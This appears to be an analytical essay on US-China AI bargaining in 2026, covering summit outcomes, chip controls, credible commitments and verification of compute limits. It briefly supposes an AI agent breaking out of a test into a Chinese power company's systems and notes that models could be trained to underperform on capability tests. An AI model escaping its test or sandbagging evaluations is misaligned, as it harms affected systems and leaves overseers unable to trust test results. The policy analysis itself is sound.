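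An official who hears the same warning from a company, a campaign group and a popular video should count them as one source if the same companies paid for all three. The warning may still be true. AISI's finding that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as an American model from June would be just as alarming if an advertisement quoted it, and an official can check the finding without trusting the advertiser. But a paid message with no testable claim should not change the official's estimate of how close China is to catching up.

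Chinese state media have the opposite interest, since Beijing benefits if Americans come to believe that lobbyists invented the whole threat. They can serve that interest with accurate reporting. Xinhua's article on Clayton's appointment draws on the *Wall Street Journal* and on a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which three-quarters of Americans worried that AI companies were doing far too little to prevent serious harm. It ends by noting that the White House accord has no legal force. This all matches American accounts, but someone who read only such articles would learn a good deal about distrust of American AI companies and nothing about the safety of Chinese ones. An official can likewise learn from the *Wired* story who paid for some of the warnings, but the size of the Chinese lag still has to come from tests and chip counts.

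## Bargaining between Washington and Beijing

A limit that binds only American developers gives Chinese developers time to catch up, so a lasting limit needs Beijing's agreement. The two governments talked about AI repeatedly in 2026. The terms they could agree on depended partly on how each judged the gap between American and Chinese AI.

### When a deal is possible

In 1995 James Fearon asked why states fight wars when a settlement would leave both better off. His answer starts from the bargaining range, the set of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting. The same reasoning applies to an AI race if the two governments could divide the prize by agreement. The prize is everything the winner would gain, including markets, military advantages and influence over other countries.

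Washington thinks it has an 80 percent chance of winning and expects to lose 10 percent of the prize by racing. Racing is therefore worth 70 percent of the prize to Washington, and it will reject any deal that offers less. Beijing thinks Washington has only a 50 percent chance and also expects to lose 10 percent of the prize by racing, so racing is worth 40 percent to Beijing. Beijing will therefore concede at most 60 percent, which is less than Washington will accept.

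In general, a deal exists if

W − B ≤ cost to Washington + cost to Beijing

where W is Washington's estimate of its own chance and B is Beijing's estimate of Washington's chance. In the example, the estimates differ by 30 points and the costs add up to only 20. If a shared danger, such as losing control of the AI, raises the cost to 20 percent each, Washington will accept 60 percent and Beijing will concede up to 70. Both then prefer any split in that range to a race.

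The danger helps the two governments reach a deal only if they believe in it, and a government gets a worse deal if it is the only one that does. If Washington's cost rose to 20 percent and Beijing's stayed the same, Washington would settle for 60, the most that Beijing would concede, and Beijing would be as well off as in a race. If Washington's fear grew further, Beijing could do better than in a race. Each side therefore has a reason to look less worried than it is. China's dismissal of extinction warnings as "fearmongering" in September fits that incentive, although the *Qiushi* essay of November suggests that some Party theorists share the worry.

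A government that values the prize more highly is also harder to satisfy, because the same losses are a smaller share of the prize's value. *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's warning that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race. If Washington came to value the prize four times as highly, losses worth 20 percent of it would fall to 5 percent. Washington would then demand 75 percent of the prize, but Beijing would still concede no more than 70 percent.

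ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quotes Trump's version, "Whoever wins with AI wins". This version leaves even less room for a bargain, because nobody can divide a prize that goes entirely to the winner. Fearon doubted that indivisible prizes often prevent a settlement, since states can usually compensate each other with something else. Washington and Beijing can trade concessions on chips, tariffs and minerals.

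### How a bluff can destroy a deal

Each government knows things about its own strength that the other cannot see, and can gain by misrepresenting them. Suppose Washington has an 80 percent chance of winning the race, Beijing privately agrees, and each side would lose the equivalent of 10 percent of the stakes by racing. Both would prefer any deal that gave Washington between 70 and 90 percent of the stakes to racing. But Beijing could do better by pretending the odds were even, because if Washington believed this, it would settle for as little as 40 percent.

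If Washington does not believe the bluff, Beijing has to admit it or keep refusing to concede more than 60. Refusing protects Beijing's reputation but loses a deal both sides wanted. A follower that exaggerates can therefore end up in a race it expects to lose.

A leader that dismisses every claim makes the opposite mistake. Suppose the odds are even and Beijing truthfully says so, but Washington has heard too many boasts and still puts its own chance of winning at 80 percent. Washington demands 70 percent of the prize, Beijing offers 60, and they race. The race is worth only 40 percent of the prize to Washington, less than the offer it turned down.

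The country that is ahead can also exaggerate its lead. Brookings' June 2026 podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* opens with a clip in which Treasury Secretary Bessent describes the Chinese as "trailing substantially". If he wanted a large share for the United States, he would have reason to say this whatever the test results were.

Good measurements can make a deal possible even if the two sides still disagree. If tests persuaded Washington to lower its estimate from 80 to 72 percent and Beijing to raise its estimate from 50 to 55 percent, the estimates would still differ by 17 points, but any share between 62 and 65 percent would suit both. Tests of released models can help narrow the disagreement, but they cannot settle a dispute over unreleased models, which both sides have reasons to hide.

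### Beijing in May

The first meeting followed a tense spring. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists American sanctions on Chinese companies and a memo in which the White House accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI.

The White House's list of results, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers aircraft, farm goods, two new boards for trade and investment, and a Chinese promise to address shortages of rare earths and other critical minerals. It does not mention AI or chips. Two days later, on 19 May, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that Trump and Xi had also agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to the Chinese government's website, gov.cn.

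Washington's later conduct supports that claim. *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported that the two sides were preparing talks under Bessent, the first official talks of Trump's second term devoted only to AI. The White House may have left AI out in May because it had nothing concrete to show, or because it preferred to present the visit as a success for farmers and factories.

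Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes the two countries' first official dialogue on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva dialogue did not continue after the administration changed in Washington.

### Washington in September

Xi's visit to the White House produced the clearest agreement of the year. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes the AI items in the White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The governments would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, meet again by November, and set up a channel for reporting incidents. The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach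 consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), has the same dialogue, date and channel, but calls the technology AI. It also includes a plan for the two militaries to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

In his talks with Trump, Xi asked for more than a hotline. He said the two countries should draw on each other's strengths and "not guard against each other", according to *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. American officials could fairly take this as a complaint about export controls. Xi also wanted both countries to prevent the misuse of AI and keep it under human control. The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026) reports that his foreign minister, Wang Yi, later said the presidents had agreed to work together against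 misuse.

The channel could, for example, keep Beijing from mistaking an accident for an American attack if an American developer's agent broke out of a test and into a Chinese power company's systems. But Berkowitz notes that the governments had not made clear which incidents the channel would cover. By mid-November, they still had not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

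In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren suggest modeling the dialogue on the agreement under which the two militaries consult on safety at sea. They think such talks last when meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and both sides get something practical. By those standards, an incident channel is a better start than a general treaty on AI. It also requires little goodwill. R. David Edelman, a former American cyber diplomat, said in a 2026 Brookings podcast that the long-running unofficial talks on military AI rest on mutual interest, without mutual trust.

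### Shenzhen in November

On 10 November, a week before the third meeting, Bessent set out American expectations in a speech in New York. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the dialogue to cover how to test advanced models before release and how to keep human judgment in command. A summary of the speech, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow development.

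The presidents met on 19 November and publicly disagreed about AI regulation. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, and Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) interpreted his remarks as a rejection of global regulation. Xi called for closer contact and coordination to prevent AI risks, according to Xinhua's Russian-language account. Xinhua also reports that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship as a whole.

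The most striking result was an agreement on human involvement in military AI decisions, which Bessent alone disclosed a day later. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he describes it in two ways. He says humans should always take part in any military decision made with AI, which would cover the choice of a single target. He also says AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", which could leave small attacks to machines. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the arrangement would work.

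Even the stricter version might change little in practice. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is involved in the decision but may just trust the machine. Edelman warns against such trust in the June podcast and recalls Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 rightly distrusted a computer's report of an American missile attack.

The accounts from the three meetings compare as follows:

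| Subject | Washington's account | Beijing's account | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official talks on AI | Not on the May list; in September, a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" | Announced in May; in September, an "AI dialogue" | Agreed, by both accounts |
| Incident channel | Yes | Yes | Agreed, but with no public threshold for an alert |
| The term "super intelligence" | Both sides will use it | The September documents use "AI" | Announced by Washington |
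| Exchange of testing methods | Bessent expected it | An exchange of views on risks and benefits | An American expectation |
| Humans in military decisions | Agreed in Shenzhen, according to Bessent | Xi wants AI under human control at all times | Announced by Washington; Xi's published words are more general |
| Joint prevention of misuse | Dialogue on "risks and benefits" | Agreed, according to Wang | Announced by Beijing |

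So the firmest commitments of 2026 were to talk and to report accidents. CBS News found no major breakthroughs in September, although analysts valued the new working groups because they could keep disputes from escalating. In the bargaining model, a communication channel slightly reduces the pressure for a larger deal because it makes racing safer. The channel is still worth having, since a misunderstood accident could do more harm than the loss of that pressure.

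### Chips as leverage

Washington can use export controls both to slow China and to bargain with it, but these purposes conflict. To use the controls in a bargain, Washington must be willing to relax them in return for a concession, and officials who regard them as essential to national security will not want to do that.

On 16 November, three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said afterwards that Nvidia's H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence, but that Chinese buyers had ordered few of them. He attributed this to China's wish to build its own chips, which he thought were probably many years behind.

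If Beijing does not want H200s, offering more of them will win Washington few concessions. But weak orders do not prove that Chinese companies don't want the chip, since they had earlier waited months for their own government's permission to order it. Beijing may be holding them back to help Huawei or to show that it won't make concessions in exchange for chips. Washington could test this by offering better chips or access to rented ones.

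Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks the controls slow Chinese developers now but also push China to build a complete chip industry of its own. If he is right, Washington's leverage will shrink each year. That favours trading some of it early, provided China offers something lasting in return.

Renting chips to China is better for bargaining than selling them. Washington cannot take back a chip that it has sold, so a Chinese government that received a million chips for a promise could break the promise and keep the chips. If the chips are rented, the owner can cut off access within a day. The November rules therefore closed the kind of access that Washington could most easily make conditional on good behaviour. Renting gives only partial protection, though, because a company that has finished training a model on rented chips keeps the model.

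Controls may also make a deal harder to reach by increasing disagreement about who is likely to win. American officials who trust the controls will think an American victory more likely, but Chinese officials who expect their own factories to succeed will not.

Beijing's own leverage includes the minerals on the May list, such as neodymium and yttrium, which manufacturers use in magnets, lasers and other components. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) suggests that Xi was trying to prevent new tariffs and export controls and to buy time. He got time on tariffs, but the calmer relationship did not protect China's supply of computing power from the November restrictions. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, with a package of tariff cuts still unfinished.

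### What each side could ask of American developers

Any serious deal would have to cover Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, even though they are private companies. Chinese officials may not regard them as private in the usual sense. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites a study of AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that mastered the board game Go. Chinese military researchers treated the company's achievement as part of American state power. The CIA's briefings for AI companies are unlikely to have changed that view.

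Both governments have agreed in principle to notify each other of AI incidents, and Bessent pressed for this before the September summit. Washington can only pass on what developers tell it, so notification depends on domestic rules for reporting incidents, which the Super Intelligence Force is reviewing. A company may resist reporting what its model did because that would also show rivals what the model can do. To reduce this concern, the two governments could limit alerts to the systems affected, the time of the incident and the steps needed to stop the damage.

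**Limits on pace.** Xi's published remarks in September contain no request for American companies to slow down, and the outcomes that the two governments announced include no such limit. Officials may have raised the idea in private. If they do negotiate one, its form will decide who benefits. The table assumes an American lead of six months and Chinese developers who otherwise keep their pace:

| Limit | American lead when it ends |
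|---|---|
| Both countries stop for three months | 6 months |
| Only American developers stop for three months | 3 months |
| For six months, nobody may go beyond the best current American model | None |

A simultaneous stop keeps the follower behind, while a ceiling on ability lets it catch up. Washington should therefore prefer a stop and Beijing a ceiling, even if both sincerely want more time for safety. They could compromise on a short stop followed by a ceiling, or on a ceiling that Washington accepts in return for keeping its chip controls.

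China could ask to test the strongest American models, as AISI and CAISI can, and could fairly point out that Western testers already examine Chinese open weights. The announced outcomes do not include such access, and the American restrictions on Mythos in June went in the opposite direction. Developers would fear distillation, but a safety test might need only 5,000 answers, while a large distillation effort might collect ten million. The developer could also run the test itself under observation and release only the scores. Bessent's planned exchange of testing methods would be a natural first step, because each side could then run the other's tests on its own models.

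Washington's main demand concerning American AI companies is that China stop copying their models through distillation. A ban would be hard to enforce against a government that denies the practice, but Washington could offer paid, supervised access to the models in exchange for account records that help trace violations.

### Making a promise believable

If the two governments agreed on a limit, each would still have to believe that the other would keep to it. Patell and Guest examine a related promise, that the United States would not use very powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. That promise concerns how AI is used rather than how fast it is developed, but a promise not to race faces the same two obstacles.

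The first problem, the power shift problem, is that a penalty that looks large today may look trivial to a country that AI has made much richer and stronger. The second, the type shift problem, is that leaders are replaced or change their minds. The Geneva channel is a small example of this, since it disappeared with the administration that set it up.

These problems weaken most of the costly signals that work in ordinary diplomacy. If Washington closed a $10 billion data centre to prove that it was not racing, Beijing would learn little, because a government secretly planning a dash for superintelligence would also give up $10 billion if this persuaded China to slow down for a year. Patell and Guest argue that an aggressive state will always match what a sincere one spends in advance, because it has more to gain from calming its rival.

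A public promise works better in theory, because breaking it damages a government's reputation. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, and a country that had become dominant would have little reason to care what others thought.

Patell and Guest see more hope in a deposit that a state forfeits if it breaks its word and recovers if it keeps it. The deposit works if

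deposit × chance of being caught > expected gain from cheating

If a secret dash offered a 10 percent chance of gaining $5 trillion, the expected gain would be $500 billion. If detection were certain, a deposit slightly larger than that would be enough to deter it. If inspectors caught only one dash in four, the deposit would have to exceed $2 trillion. No government has ever posted that much, and a third party would have to hold it somewhere that a newly dominant state could not seize it.

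Partial reassurance can be enough for China. It would have reason to fear only if AI could give a country decisive power, the United States were going to get that power, and Washington would use it against China. Suppose Beijing puts these chances at 30, 50 and 40 percent, which multiply to an overall risk of 6 percent. Measures that halved the chance of Washington using its power against China would reduce the overall risk to 3 percent. If Beijing would consider a preventive attack only above 5 percent, even imperfect measures would be worth having.

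Patell and Guest also discuss foreclosure guarantees, which would make the forbidden act impossible. A developer could train its models to respect other countries' sovereignty and refuse to help attack them. But nobody can yet make a model refuse reliably, and anyone who holds the weights can cheaply train the refusal away. Limits built into the chips would be harder to remove, but the technology may take several more years to develop. The closest equivalent for a promise not to race would be to put the chips where their owner cannot use them for a forbidden training run without the other side noticing.

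### Checking what the chips are doing

An inspector has to establish that the known systems stay within the limit and that there are no unknown ones. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check the known systems. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and developers would keep records of each large run. Inspectors could then repeat small parts of the run to check the records.

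Inspectors would not need to check many chips. If a country declared two million chips and used 100,000 of them for a forbidden run, a random sample of 60 would include at least one chip from that run 95 percent of the time. In a 2025 study of verification, Mauricio Baker and colleagues add other layers, including monitoring devices attached to the chips and protection for whistleblowers, so that a cheater would have to defeat several at once. Many of these tools do not exist yet or have not been tested against serious attempts to defeat them.

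The most basic objection is that a country could hide chips at secret sites. If the 100,000 chips are missing from the declaration, inspectors will not find them by sampling declared chips. Counting chips as they leave the factory would solve this for new chips, since few companies can make them, but not for those already in use. The uncertainty about smuggled chips in China alone is large enough that several large clusters could go undetected. Inspectors would have to rely on whistleblowers and power records to find these older chips, though the problem should shrink as they wear out and fall behind newer ones.

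Better methods also weaken any limit based on computing power. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a run that needs 100,000 chips today would need 12,500 in two years, which is much easier to hide. The limit would have to fall at the same rate, until it applied to universities and ordinary businesses. A limit based on tested abilities would stay useful for longer, but inspectors would need access to the models, and developers could train them to underperform.

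The last objection is that inspection exposes secrets. The records that prove what a chip computed also contain the training methods that rivals most want to copy, and a complete list of data centres would help saboteurs choose targets. Inspectors could reduce the risk of copying by checking records on isolated computers that both governments had examined, and by taking away only a yes-or-no result. The risk of sabotage is harder to avoid, although satellites already show where most of the largest sites are.

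The country that is behind needs faster inspections than the country that is ahead. Suppose the United States leads by six months, both countries promise to stop development, and inspectors take four months to discover a violation. If China cheats, the United States still leads by two months when inspectors find out. If American companies cheat, China is ten months behind by then. Identical inspections would therefore protect the United States better than China, so China would have good reason to ask for quicker access to American data centres than it offered to its own.
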